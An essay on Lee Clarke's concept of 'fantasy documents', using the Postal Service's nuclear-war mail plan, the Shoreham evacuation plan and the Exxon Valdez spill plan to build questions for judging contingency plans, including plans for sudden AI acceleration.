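# Symbolic and usable contingency plans: fantasy documents and how to judge plans for AI acceleration

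## What a fantasy document is

A contingency plan is a written account of what an organisation will do if some bad event happens, including who takes charge, what equipment they use, whom they warn and how fast. Laws and licences often require a company to write one before it runs a nuclear power station or ships oil, and governments write their own for wars, floods and epidemics. People could carry out some of these plans, but others describe a response that nobody knows how to deliver, and they matter mostly because they reassure the public and the regulator. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, called these fantasy documents in a 1999 book. AI companies and governments now write contingency plans for dangerous models, for AI systems that act without permission and for a sudden speed-up of AI progress. Readers of those plans, like Clarke, need a way to tell before the event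 whether a plan would work.

### Mail after a nuclear war

One of Clarke's odder cases is a sixteen-chapter manual that the US Postal Service issued in December 1981 on handling the mail if nuclear war came. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (2)* (1982) lists its provisions for change-of-address forms, for calling up retired letter carriers and for screening parcels for radioactivity. According to Time's *Americana*, managers would temporarily suspend express, registered, certified and special delivery, but first-class letters would keep their priority, and carriers would deliver them even if survivors had run out of stamps. The plan also specified who would replace whom in case of death and what transport they could use, according to Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book. If Washington was destroyed, Memphis would run the national service, and if Memphis was destroyed too,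 San Bruno, California, would take over. The artist Mariona Barkus depicted this line of succession in *Nuclear Mail* (1982).

Ralph Jusell, the Postal Service's civil defence coordinator, defended the plan at a hearing in the House of Representatives, saying, "Those that are left will get their mail." According to Guillén, the members asked who among the survivors would be able to write letters or pay bills, and who would be there to read the letters or deposit the payments.

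People laughed at this plan, but the Postal Service had drawn it up to meet a federal requirement. *The Postal Service's Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War*, a history by the agency's own historian, begins with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 and an April 1952 order from President Truman. The order required every federal agency to plan what resources it would provide in an emergency and how it would keep up its essential functions. In 1955 the Postmaster General told the head of every postal facility to draw up a line of succession. In 1959 the department sent every post office a carton of emergency change-of-address cards and a carton of safety notification cards, which displaced people could mail for free to tell their families where they were.

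Much of that was sensible. A line of succession costs almost nothing and is just as useful after a fire. The cards could have helped families find each other after an evacuation or an attack on only a few places. The problem is that Jusell's sentence put no limit on the size of the attack. To deliver a letter, the Postal Service needs roads, fuel, a living carrier and a recipient it can find. The congressional question added banks and correspondents to that list. Nobody could know how much of this would remain after a general nuclear war, and the Postal Service controlled very little of it.

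### Clarke's definition

In his own summary of *Mission Improbable*, Clarke says he is writing about how managers can create the impression that they can do things that are "probably impossible". His examples are officials who think they can rebuild a society after nuclear war, evacuate huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown or clean up an enormous oil spill. He argues that these fantasies differ from others because people present them as real promises that can be kept. Organisations put the promises into plans, which they use to convince audiences that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in charge.

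A fantasy document is a plan whose authors promise to control an event without having shown that they can, and it serves mainly to persuade an audience. "Symbolic plan" is a plainer name for the same thing. A plan is usable if tests or experience show that its people, equipment, authority and timing are sufficient for the event it names.

The word "demonstrated" sets a weaker standard than the publisher's summary of Clarke's book, which describes plans that have "no chance to succeed". It is hard to prove in advance that a plan has no chance when nobody has seen the event it is for. It is much easier to ask the planners for evidence that they can do what they promise and to find that they have none. The drawback of the weaker standard is that everything anyone does for the first time is undemonstrated. NASA had never landed a person on the Moon before July 1969, but it had flown the rocket,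 the capsule and the landing craft, and two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had taken the landing craft down to about fifteen kilometres above the surface. A plan for an unprecedented event isn't a fantasy if people have rehearsed its parts and those parts add up to what the plan promises. It is a fantasy if nobody has tried the parts, or if the parts together would fall short of the promise.

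The promise is a firm commitment to an outcome. "We will try to keep some mail moving" would have been a more modest aim and harder to mock. In a 2010 interview with Grist, a few weeks into the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, Clarke said an honest oil executive would have to tell the public that spills are a risk of doing business, that the company will do its best to prevent another, and that life is full of risks. He thought no executive or regulator could say so at a press conference.

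The event that a fantasy document plans for has little or no precedent. Guillén separates known and fairly frequent disasters, such as floods, snowstorms and train wrecks, from massive and rare ones, such as a nuclear accident or nuclear war, whose consequences are hard to predict. Size alone can put an event in the second group. Oil companies had cleaned up small spills in enclosed water with some success, but this taught them little about a tanker spilling its oil into open sea off Alaska.

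The audience is usually outside the organisation, such as a regulator deciding whether to grant a licence, a legislature, or the people who live near the plant, but it may also include the planners. According to the publisher's summary, the plans serve both the organisations and the public as symbols of control, order and stability. A writer in Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, similarly complains that in everyday disaster planning, complicated documents full of specific actions "make us feel prepared". Guillén thought that Clarke should have treated the documents as part of an organisation's culture as well as a tool of persuasion, and asked how they affect the daily decisions of the people who own them.

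### From uncertainty to risk

Another ingredient, which Guillén thinks may be the key contribution of the book, is the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight made this distinction in 1921, using "risk" for cases where people know the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't. A power company that has repaired its lines after hundreds of storms knows roughly how often storms come, how many crews it needs and how long the repairs take. It can multiply the probability of a storm by the damage to get an expected loss, then decide whether to accept it. Krieger (2019), in *Riding Uncertainty*, applies Knight's distinction to planners and goes somewhat further. In his hard cases, people lack the list of possible outcomes as well as their probabilities, and they don't know that they lack it.

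A clean record is weak evidence of low risk. Thirty-six years passed between 1945 and the Postal Service's manual without a nuclear attack. If each year carried the same independent probability *p* of an attack, the chance of thirty-six years without one would be (1 − *p*)³⁶, which stays above 5 per cent for every value of *p* up to just under 8 per cent. At the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk of one in a million and with one of one in fourteen. This calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year, which nobody who remembered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have accepted. It also covers only the chance of an attack, and there was no record at all from which to estimate the chance that the mail would get through afterwards.

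Guillén writes that organisations use fantasy documents to translate uncertainty into risk, "acceptable risk, that is". They do this mostly by claiming that an unfamiliar event resembles a familiar one, which Clarke calls an apparent affinity. An electricity company, for example, models its plan for a reactor accident on its plans for storms. Once people accept the likeness, the planner can fill in figures for staff, vehicles and hours. These figures make the plan look as though it deals with a known risk. They may be accurate for a storm, but they don't reduce anyone's ignorance about a reactor accident.

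### No one has to lie

Clarke once spoke about fantasy documents at a conference full of regulators and oil-industry people, and the talk went down badly. He told Grist that afterwards, while he was waiting for a cab, a man quietly conceded the point but added that people in the business "kind of have to pretend" they have an answer to a spill.

Suppose that man, knowing what he did, had signed an oil-spill plan with a colleague who sincerely believed in it. He would have lied and his colleague would not, but the public would have received the same plan, without the means to carry it out. Unlike a lie, a fantasy document is defined by what its authors can do rather than what they believe, so a reader can identify one without guessing what anyone believed. Clarke himself describes a world in which people "have to think they can control the uncontrollable", which sounds more like a condition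 of the job than fraud.

In Clarke's cases, the pressure behind fantasy documents comes from social and political conflict rather than a wish to deceive. The conflict is mostly among organisations, and it involves managers, regulatory agencies, local governments, courts, consulting firms, protest groups and the press. Guillén credits Clarke with an unusual explanation, since one might expect powerful managers to orchestrate the documents.

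The mechanism is easiest to see when a company needs a licence and the law requires an emergency plan to get one. Opponents attack the plan for what it leaves out, and the company hires consultants to add the missing chapter. The regulator could reject the result, but if no better plan is possible, rejection means shutting down the activity, and few regulators have the mandate or the political backing for that. If the dispute reaches a court, the court may well ask whether the company met the requirement to plan, rather than whether anyone could carry the plan out. Everyone in this sequence can behave reasonably from their own point of view. Clarke put it more bluntly to Grist, saying that the country needs energy and so everyone takes part in "an elaborate charade". He also said that a company that admits there is little to be done creates "a big political opportunity for somebody".

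The Postal Service had no licence at stake, but it was under a presidential order to plan for continuity, and it had critics. Congress paid attention in 1982 partly because of supporters of the nuclear freeze, a campaign to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from adding to their nuclear arsenals. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they thought such planning was silly and dangerous. If postal planning made nuclear war look survivable, they had as much reason to object to a good plan as to a bad one.

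I think Guillén's reading implies fairly directly that a long, detailed plan is poor evidence of readiness. Its detail may reflect only how many objections its writers had to answer.

### Neighbouring ideas

The term "fantasy document" has been used more widely since 1999. In 2009 Thomas Birkland applied it to the "lessons learned" reports that follow disasters, which he thinks agencies often produce to prove that someone in authority has done something. Hudson's *Fantasy documents* quotes Birkland's summary and credits him with inventing the term, though Clarke's book came out ten years earlier. Like Clarke's fantasy documents, these reports have an audience to satisfy, but they don't promise to control a future disaster. Several other concepts are closer to Clarke's and are worth distinguishing because each calls for a different remedy.

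A fantasy document differs from a merely bad plan in that it could not be fixed with means that already exist. By the end of 1964 the government had designated about 1,500 postal buildings as fallout shelters, with room for 1.3 million people, and had stocked them with water, medicine and crackers. In 1977 the Postal Service told its postmasters that tests showed the food and medicine had probably become unsafe. Someone with a budget could have fixed that within months by buying new supplies. No budget, however, would have enabled the Postal Service to guarantee mail delivery after a general nuclear war.

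The outcome of a crisis is a less reliable guide to whether the plan was a fantasy document. Eriksson and McConnell, in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, point out that failures of planning do not automatically lead to a flawed response, because planners can anticipate only some of the many things that shape it. McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues, in *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, likewise hold that responders must improvise because human foresight is limited and disasters change as they unfold. A good rescue can follow a poor plan, or even a fantasy document if responders ignore it and think of something better.

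In *Disaster Response*, Auf der Heide describes a related failing among emergency services, "paper plan syndrome", which is the belief that an organisation is prepared once it has written its plan, whether or not anyone has trained for it, paid for it or read it. The cure is to train people and buy the equipment. The US Post Office Department had more than a paper plan. In 1956 the post office at Beckley, West Virginia, was one of 38 postal installations in its region that held civil defence drills at the same time. Beckley had four of the 25,000 trucks nationwide with civil defence markings, and by 1968 the department had trained 6,000 employees to use radiation instruments. But the drills could not show that the mail would survive a nuclear war, because they were held in undamaged towns. Auf der Heide (2004) argues in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* that planning is only as good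 as the assumptions beneath it, and training alone cannot correct those assumptions.

Sociologists would probably first describe fantasy documents as a form of "decoupling", but they differ from it because staff cannot close the gap between a fantasy document and practice by deciding to follow it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, and that they gain legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival by doing so. Since the expected structure often fits the daily work badly, they keep it on paper and carry on working as before. Fantasy documents plainly serve legitimacy in the same way. The difference shows in a scheme that Clarke praised in the Grist interview, under which pilots can report dangerous situations to the aviation regulator anonymously and without fear of reprisal.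 If an airline set up a similar scheme and left the reports unread, that would be pure decoupling. The airline could start reading the reports tomorrow, and the scheme would work, as it has elsewhere.

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a later review of the research Meyer and Rowan's work inspired, describes how organisations that conform to the same expectations come to resemble one another. If ten companies in an industry have similar plans, they may have copied the same form, so their agreement is weak evidence that the plans are sound.

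Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself, and that the examination can become a ritual that reassures people whatever it finds. The emergency change-of-address cards show how such a ritual differs from a fantasy document. The Postal Service updated the cards and kept them in its supply centre until 2018, long after the rest of the programme had gone, and nobody ever used one in an emergency. An auditor who checked whether they were in stock and up to date would have passed them every time. That audit would have been a ritual check of a fantasy document. An inspector can easily add to the reassurance a plan gives by confirming that it exists and has the right signatures.

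### AI acceleration

AI acceleration means a marked speed-up of AI progress, especially one caused by AI systems doing AI research. Much of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and companies already use their models for this work. If a model takes over part of it, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the extreme form, in which a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. How fast this loop could run is in dispute. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. The fifth then takes under three months, and the whole series takes less than forty months, however many generations it has. But if each improvement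 is harder to find than the last, or if researchers have to wait for chips and slow experiments, each generation may take as long as the one before or longer, so that progress keeps its old pace or slows down.

Planning beforehand matters because institutions don't speed up along with the models. A legislature may need years to pass a law. A company that might have to stop a training run needs to have settled who can order the stop and on what evidence. Two governments that might want to check each other's conduct need inspectors and methods that take a long time to arrange. If the crucial period lasts months, people will mostly have to use what they prepared earlier. But no one has experienced an intelligence explosion, the uncertainty goes beyond Knight's sense of unknown odds, and several audiences want to hear that someone has the situation under control. Clarke found that people wrote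 fantasy documents under these conditions.

### Questions for judging a plan

In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke (1989) objected to calling an organisation "effective" without saying for what, for whom and when. He asked how far ahead an organisation must plan competently to be called effective, and admitted that he couldn't answer. Anyone who judges a plan needs similar questions, specific enough that the planners' answers can be wrong. Six questions cover most of what matters in a plan.

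- What was the plan required for? Truman required continuity of essential functions, which is why the Postal Service wrote about keeping letters moving and not about whether letters would matter.
- What experience supports it? The Postal Service had plenty of experience of forwarding mail for people who move house. None of it came from a country under nuclear attack.
- Do the quantities match the event? The shelter planners could have answered this one. A drum of 17.5 gallons holds 70 quarts, which is a quart a day for five people for two weeks, just as they intended. A judge of the mail plan would ask for the same sum with surviving carriers, vehicles and fuel.
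- How likely is it that every step works? Delivery after an attack needs a long chain of things to go right, and a plan can look strong at each link while the chance of the whole chain holding is small.
- Has anyone tested it, and under conditions how close to the real ones? The answer for Beckley is yes to the first half.
- What happened when people needed it? For the postal plan there is no answer, and for most plans against rare disasters there won't be one until it is too late to use it. The oil industry's plans for Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico did meet their event.

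## Asking what a plan was required for and what experience it rests on

The first thing to find out about a plan is what its owner gets in exchange for it, which is usually a permission or a budget. The terms of that permission or budget show which facts the planners had to establish and which they didn't. The second thing to find out is who has done anything similar to what the plan describes, and how similar it was.

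Shoreham, a nuclear power station on the north shore of Long Island, is a good case to practise on, because the fight over its evacuation plan lasted most of the 1980s and left thousands of pages of testimony. Clarke wrote about it in 1996 with Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, treating the plan as a fantasy document. *Charles Perrow CV* lists consulting and testimony in 1986 for the county legislature, which was trying to stop the plant, so the regulator's records are a safer source for the facts.

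### Why Shoreham needed a plan

The Long Island Lighting Company, or LILCO, applied in 1968 to build the plant. In 1970 the executive of Suffolk County, where the plant stands, urged the federal regulator of the time to license construction at once. According to News 12's *power of the people*, the regulator held 70 public hearings over three years and gave its initial approval in 1973, and LILCO said it would finish in 1977.

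In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and local officials found that they had no workable plan for evacuating the public. The following year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency planning for the area around a plant a condition of an operating licence. LILCO had already spent years building its plant, which eventually cost more than $5 billion. Without a plan, it could not earn anything from it.

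According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appeal board (1985), the NRC had to find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency, both on and off the site. Off the site, planners had to prepare for two zones. The danger was the radioactive plume within about ten miles, and contaminated food and water within about fifty. GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* (1986) explains that state and local governments usually write the off-site plan and submit it to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for review.

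Suffolk County helped with the planning until early 1982, when it began to have doubts. It then passed resolutions declaring that no local plan could adequately protect its residents and that it would neither adopt nor carry one out. New York State backed the county. The county's argument was serious because Long Island is narrow, its main roads run west towards New York City, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to get away. As Guillén notes, getting so many people off the island would be slow even if everyone stayed calm and followed instructions.

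The county asked the NRC to end the proceeding, arguing that the reactor could not be licensed without a local plan. Accepting that argument would have let a local government veto a nearly finished reactor. The NRC refused and held that it had to consider any plan the company might submit, which invited the company to write a plan for work that police forces and county officials normally do.

### A power company stands in for a county

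Under the plan LILCO filed in May 1983, its own employees would carry out the evacuation with help from federal agencies and private contractors, but without anyone from the county or the state. They would direct traffic, block roads, tow away stalled cars, sound the sirens, advise the public on whether to leave and hand out petrol from tank trucks. The company later set up the Local Emergency Response Organization to do this job, which no applicant for a reactor licence had taken on before.

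In February 1985 a New York court ruled that LILCO, as a private company, could not legally perform key parts of the plan, because state law reserved them for governments. LILCO replied that federal law overrode state law, that officials would help anyway in a real emergency, and that the NRC's rules didn't require most of the forbidden tasks. The three-judge licensing board that heard the case rejected all three arguments, and the appeal board upheld the result.

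In July 1986 the five-member Commission that heads the NRC considered the argument that officials would help anyway. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, it told the licensing board to assume that the county would act responsibly in an emergency and use LILCO's plan as its best source of information. That is believable, and by 1985 the county executive himself was saying that the county would respond. But the assumption covered only willingness, and left open whether police officers would know which roads to close and how fast untrained people could carry out a plan that their employer had refused to adopt.

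A federal court of appeals ruled in March 1987 that the county could lawfully stay out of the planning (*Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of*, 1987, summarised in Environmental Law Reporter). The company could not lawfully take the county's place, yet the NRC assumed that the two would work together in an emergency.

### The exercise of February 1986

The licence also depended on a test of the plan. When FEMA scheduled one for 13 February 1986, Suffolk County made it a crime to take part in any exercise in which someone played a county official. *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986) records that a federal court struck the law down three days before the exercise. The company then went ahead with more than 1,000 of its people.

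The licensing board gave its verdict in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988). During the exercise, FEMA's evaluators sent surprise messages reporting that a gravel truck and a fuel truck had blocked evacuation routes. The coordinator who received them did not tell his superiors or colleagues, and he gave incomplete details to the people who were to investigate. Many traffic posts were unstaffed until well after the roads would have jammed. Most traffic guides couldn't tell drivers how to reach the Nassau Coliseum, where evacuees were supposed to go. LILCO answered that giving directions had never been part of the guides' job. Some of the emergency broadcasts gave conflicting advice, and staff at the news centre could not answer reporters' questions about the blocked roads.

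FEMA also checked the backup for a failed siren, which was to have someone drive the streets with a loudspeaker. The drive took 70 minutes in one district and 78 in another. In a third, the driver had covered about half the area after 90 minutes. FEMA thought these times excessive but classed them as a matter for improvement rather than a danger to the public.

The board decided that these were "fundamental flaws", which barred a full licence until LILCO had corrected them. LILCO argued that a flaw was fundamental only if training, new equipment or simple changes could not readily fix it. The board considered the difficulty of the fix irrelevant if the public could not count on protection in the meantime.

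This is surely right for a regulator. But LILCO's question also helps in looking for fantasy documents, because it separates a plan that people are badly prepared to carry out from one that no preparation would make workable. Late traffic guides and garbled messages are problems of the first kind, which training can fix, although the NRC's staff doubted that LILCO's training had. Each member of its large organisation trained only once a year and, unlike police officers or firefighters, had no daily emergencies to learn from. The exercise did little to address the county's original objection that no plan could protect these residents in this place.

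### How the licensing board settled the rest

By September 1988, however, a licensing board in the same proceeding had resolved the remaining issues in LILCO's favour. Its reasons, given in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988), show how a regulator can work conscientiously through a list of requirements and still leave a large gap.

Some of the answers were good. LILCO had named a local radio station, WALK, to broadcast its warnings, but the station withdrew. LILCO then chose WPLR in Connecticut, whose participation also became doubtful. In its tenth revision of the plan, the company stopped relying on a promise from one station and turned to New York State's existing emergency network, led by WCBS in New York City, with about thirty stations on Long Island. Opponents complained that WCBS had signed no agreement with LILCO. The board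 replied that broadcasters already had an agreement with the state and were unlikely to withhold an evacuation order.

The argument about hospitals was narrower. The Commission had ruled that the regulations required evacuation time estimates for every facility in the zone, including hospitals, so LILCO calculated them. The opponents conceded that the figures were "close enough" but asked for an analysis of how they would vary with the assumptions. The board said that none was required. It had already declined to hear evidence on whether the receiving hospitals had room for the patients, because the Commission had sent back only the question of the estimates.

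LILCO calculated that it needed 509 school bus drivers to take all the children out in one trip, and it undertook to train 613 of its own employees. The board ruled only on the drivers, because the case before it concerned only them, and it found the supply more than adequate. It also noted that the new plan needed far more buses than the old one and that nobody had shown enough would be available, but it left the counting to the NRC's staff.

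The board reviewed LILCO's case on how the county would respond, then dismissed the opponents' objections to penalize them for disobeying its orders to disclose evidence. A court needs some power of this kind, but the penalty did not show what county police would do during a meltdown, a question that mattered as much as any in the case to people living near the plant.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, LILCO agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar about six weeks before the NRC issued the full licence in 1989. The plant never went into commercial service. New York gave up the licence and dismantled the reactor, at an estimated cost of nearly $1 billion.

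### Borrowed experience

Nobody at LILCO had ever evacuated the surroundings of a damaged reactor. Hardly anyone anywhere had. Power companies in that position leaned on the apparent affinity between a reactor accident and a storm. They had staff lists, radios and trucks for storms, and plans that had worked, as Guillén notes. Their argument, spelled out, goes something like this:

1. Power companies have managed many storms with the people, vehicles and procedures they have.
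2. A reactor accident would call for much the same work.
3. The public and the workers would behave much as they do in a storm.
4. So the companies can manage a reactor accident.

The company's experience with storms is usually real, so opponents waste their time disputing it. The comparison between storms and nuclear accidents is also partly valid. In any emergency, a telephone tree works the same way, a bus carries sixty children, and a shelter needs beds and food.

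The work in a storm and in a reactor accident is less alike than it looks. Line crews mostly go out after the wind has dropped and repair what it broke. In a reactor accident, drivers and traffic guides have to work while the danger is arriving. They cannot see or smell it, so they need instruments to know whether they are safe, and they have to trust whoever reads the instruments. Storms also give a company regular practice at the whole job, which it does not get for reactor accidents.

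Whether people behave alike is a question of fact, and two parts of it came up repeatedly at Shoreham: whether the public would leave in the numbers and from the places the planners expected, and whether the workers would come.

### Who leaves, and from where

Hurricane planners worry about people who refuse to leave, but at Three Mile Island far more people left than were advised to. On 30 March 1979, two days into the reactor accident, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, about 3,400 people in all. From a telephone survey later that year, researchers working for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people had left, 39 per cent of the population within fifteen miles.

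That is more than forty times the number whom the governor addressed. Planners should have expected some of the excess, since young children travel with their families. But most of those who left lived outside the five-mile circle, and many told the researchers that they had gone because the situation seemed dangerous and the information was confusing. Planners now use the term "shadow evacuation" for people leaving places that officials have not told them to leave. At Shoreham, people from outside the ten-mile zone could have filled the westbound roads ahead of those leaving it. Confusing broadcasts like those in the 1986 exercise could have made this more likely, so they were a worse sign than they might seem.

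The evacuation around Three Mile Island was also partly reassuring. Most evacuees drove themselves out and stayed with relatives or friends, and the roads handled the traffic. But they had several days to leave and roads in every direction.

Suffolk County commissioned surveys asking residents what they would do, and its witnesses used the answers to argue that the shadow evacuation would be large. In 1985 the licensing board ruled that such polls do not reliably predict behaviour in an emergency. This was a reasonable objection, because people answering a pollster may be expressing dislike of LILCO more than an intention. But people did leave at Three Mile Island, which supports the polls' general finding, if not their numbers. The board could have doubted the county's figures and still asked LILCO to show that its plan would work if many more people left than officials had advised.

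The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 tested the size of the emergency planning zone. Japanese guidelines called for detailed planning within eight to ten kilometres of a plant. On the evening of 11 March the prefecture ordered people within two kilometres to leave, and the national government soon extended this to three. Early the next morning the government raised the distance to ten kilometres, and that evening to twenty, which quadrupled the area. Less than twenty-two hours had passed since the first order, and some families who had moved and unpacked had to move again. In April the government added districts well beyond twenty kilometres, where wind and rain had deposited heavy contamination. They included the village of Iitate, much of it between thirty and fifty kilometres from the plant. The United States had advised its citizens to stay eighty kilometres away.

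Hospitals fared worst in the Fukushima evacuation. More than forty patients from one hospital and a nearby care home died during the evacuation or soon after, many following long bus journeys without proper care. The NRC had required LILCO to estimate how long it would take to empty a hospital, but at Fukushima the time taken mattered less than who travelled with the patients and who was ready to receive them.

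It also helps to ask what the planning zone was for. In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered widening it in line with new international guidance. Documents released after the accident show that the nuclear regulator objected, partly because a wider zone might make people anxious about plants they had been told were safe. The regulator was protecting the reassurance that the old zone provided, and radiation risk did not determine the boundary.

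### Would the bus drivers come?

According to Guillén, Clarke also thought Long Island so hard to evacuate because emergency workers may go home to their families instead of staying at their posts. Sociologists call this role abandonment, and they call the pull between duty to family and duty to the job role conflict. At Shoreham, both sides hired sociologists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's board weighed their evidence on school bus drivers at length.

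The county's evidence came mostly from surveys by Stephen Cole. In 1982 he asked school bus drivers what they would do in an accident at Shoreham. Sixty-nine per cent said they would first make sure their families were safely out of the zone, 4 per cent that they would check on them before reporting and 3 per cent that they would simply leave. Only 24 per cent said they would report for work. Among volunteer firefighters, 55 per cent said in 1982 that they would try to report quickly, but by 1988, after the Chernobyl accident, Cole put the figure at under a third. The county's witnesses also cited Lewis Killian, whose 1952 study of four disasters found that most people torn between duties chose their families or friends.

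LILCO's experts thought that emergency staff staying away was barely a problem. Russell Dynes testified that in more than 6,000 interviews by the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State, he had not found one emergency organisation that failed for this reason. In his experience, too many people turned up. Robert Kelly surveyed managers and bus drivers involved in 19 evacuations and found no refusals, though in a few evacuations up to a tenth of the drivers came late because they saw to their families first. Dennis Mileti argued that the polls pointed the other way because people decide what to do from what they see at the time. He had found that after something close to an earthquake prediction, people behaved quite differently from how they had told him they would.

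The board sided with LILCO. It held that evidence of what people have done outweighs forecasts from opinion surveys, and that the county had not shown a single case in which absent workers crippled a response.

Later research mostly supports that judgement. Trainor and Barsky (2011) wrote *Reporting for Duty* for planners around Washington who feared that firefighters, police officers and paramedics would stay at home in a catastrophe. According to the University of Delaware (2011), the report reviewed 180 documents and concluded that role conflict is common in disasters, but that abandonment is unlikely if employers take active steps to protect their staff. As a general claim, Clarke's worry about deserters is therefore weaker than his other doubts about Long Island.

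But LILCO's evidence also rested on an apparent affinity. The county's witnesses pointed out that none of Dynes's 6,000 interviews covered a radiological emergency. LILCO's own experts conceded that drivers might not do their job if they believed a plume was heading straight for their families, and compared them to someone who sees his own house on fire. In a reactor accident, many drivers could believe this, and they could be right. Kelly found no serious shortage of drivers in 19 evacuations, but that is a small sample. By the same arithmetic as for the years without a nuclear attack, it is consistent with a serious shortage in one evacuation in seven, even if nuclear evacuations are no different from the rest.

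The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi reactors provided mixed evidence. On 15 March, fearing the accident would get much worse, managers sent about 650 people to a neighbouring plant, while around seventy stayed to keep the reactors cooled with water. Firefighters and soldiers went in to help. Hospitals twenty to thirty kilometres away, where the government had told people to stay indoors, lost many of their staff in the following weeks. Few of those who left could fairly be called deserters. Schools had closed, deliveries had stopped, and nurses with small children had good reason to take them away.

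The two literatures conflict less than the lawyers' arguments did. People in recognised emergency jobs, with training and some protection, mostly report for duty. It is much less certain that people with ordinary jobs, such as school bus drivers, will do so if they think their children are exposed to an invisible danger. A planner can give drivers dosimeters, which measure how much radiation a person has received, decide in advance who will move their families, and train spare drivers. LILCO did train spare drivers, which improved its plan, although the board thought them unnecessary.

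### Moving the cities before a nuclear war

Civil defence officials stretched an analogy much further. In the 1970s the Pentagon's civil defence agency began work on crisis relocation planning, which FEMA took over when it was created in 1979. In a grave confrontation with the Soviet Union, the president would tell people in some 400 likely target areas, where roughly two-thirds of Americans lived, to move over about three days to small towns and countryside, where schools and churches would house them. The plan gave the government a civil defence programme to show to Congress and the Soviet Union, though, like the Postal Service's plan, it did not secure a licence. It was also much cheaper than building blast shelters for everybody.

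The plan drew on experience of floods and hurricanes, when Americans had evacuated in large numbers. Around half a million people left the Gulf coast ahead of Hurricane Carla in 1961. This part of the argument is sound, because most people leave when they believe a warning, they help their neighbours, and panic is rarer than films suggest.

The next step was to treat a nuclear crisis as something that gives days of notice, which it might. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, though President Kennedy told the public only on the seventh. But unlike a hurricane, a Soviet attack could have changed in response to an evacuation. The Soviet leadership could have read the emptying of American cities as preparation for a first strike, which might have led it to attack sooner, or it could have aimed some of its warheads at the host areas. A president who understood this might well have hesitated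 until it was too late to evacuate.

The planners also needed the small towns to feed and house several times their usual population. After a hurricane, help arrives from places the storm missed, and most people are home within days or weeks. After a large nuclear exchange, there might be no such places, crops and fuel supplies would be damaged, and many evacuees would have no home to return to. The planners could not learn from hurricanes how to handle this, because every successful evacuation had relied on an intact country around it. In Guillén's summary, Clarke concludes that the likeness between civil defence in a local disaster and in a nuclear war is "essentially a fantasy".

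Crisis relocation had some practical value. Evacuating the area around one threatened city or air base is a larger version of what emergency managers already do, and the route maps and shelter lists might have been useful in a chemical spill or hurricane. Many local governments still declined to take part. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to draw up a plan and sent residents a booklet telling them that their only protection was to prevent nuclear war. FEMA had given up on crisis relocation by the mid-1980s, at about the time LILCO was asking the NRC to believe that Suffolk County would respond in an emergency.

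## Comparing a plan's equipment, timing and assumptions with the event

At Shoreham, two sets of experts argued for years about whether a reactor accident resembles a storm, which is partly a matter of judgement. Oil-spill plans are less open to dispute because the oil, the equipment and the delays are measured in gallons, feet and hours. Someone with those numbers can check before a spill whether the planners could deliver what they promised.

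The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, at 12:04 a.m. on 24 March 1989. Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that July, interviewing officials and collecting documents, and compared the response with the plan meant to guide it.

### The plan and the spill

The plan belonged to the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of seven oil companies that ran the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez. State law required the plan, and Alaska's environment department had approved it. Alyeska promised to respond first to any spill in the Sound from a tanker carrying pipeline oil, and well enough that no government would need to take over. Its crews would surround the oil with floating barriers called booms and lift it off the water with skimmers. They could also burn the oil or spray it with dispersants, chemicals that break a slick into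 droplets that mix into the sea.

Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of it was maps and lists of equipment. The planners thought the most likely spill from a tanker under way, over the terminal's thirty-year life, was 1,000 barrels, or 42,000 gallons. They worked through a spill of 4,000 barrels. State regulators insisted on a much larger case, and Alyeska objected but added two pages on a spill of 200,000 barrels, which it called "highly unlikely".

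| | 4,000-barrel scenario | 200,000-barrel scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 168,000 gallons | 8.4 million gallons | About 260,000 barrels, or nearly 11 million gallons |
| Start | 6 a.m. | Daylight, summer weather | Just after midnight, in March |
| Seas | Under 5 feet | Under 5 feet | Calm for two days, then rising |
| Wind | 8 knots | 5 knots | Light for two days, 20 knots on the third, then gales |
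| Booms | Around ship and shore within 3 hours | On site within 2.5 to 5 hours | On site after 12 to 15 hours, around the ship after 35 |
| Dispersant aircraft | 9 to 17 hours | No estimate | Helicopter after 18 hours, aeroplane after 41 |
| Communications | Flawless | Flawless | Thousands of telephone calls failed |
| Coordination | All agencies in step | All agencies in step | Disputes over who was in charge |
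| Oil recovered | 25% by skimmers, 37.5% from shore | 50% at sea, 15% from shore | About 14% in all |
| Oil left behind | 2.5% | 5% | About 15% still in sediment and on beaches in 1992 |

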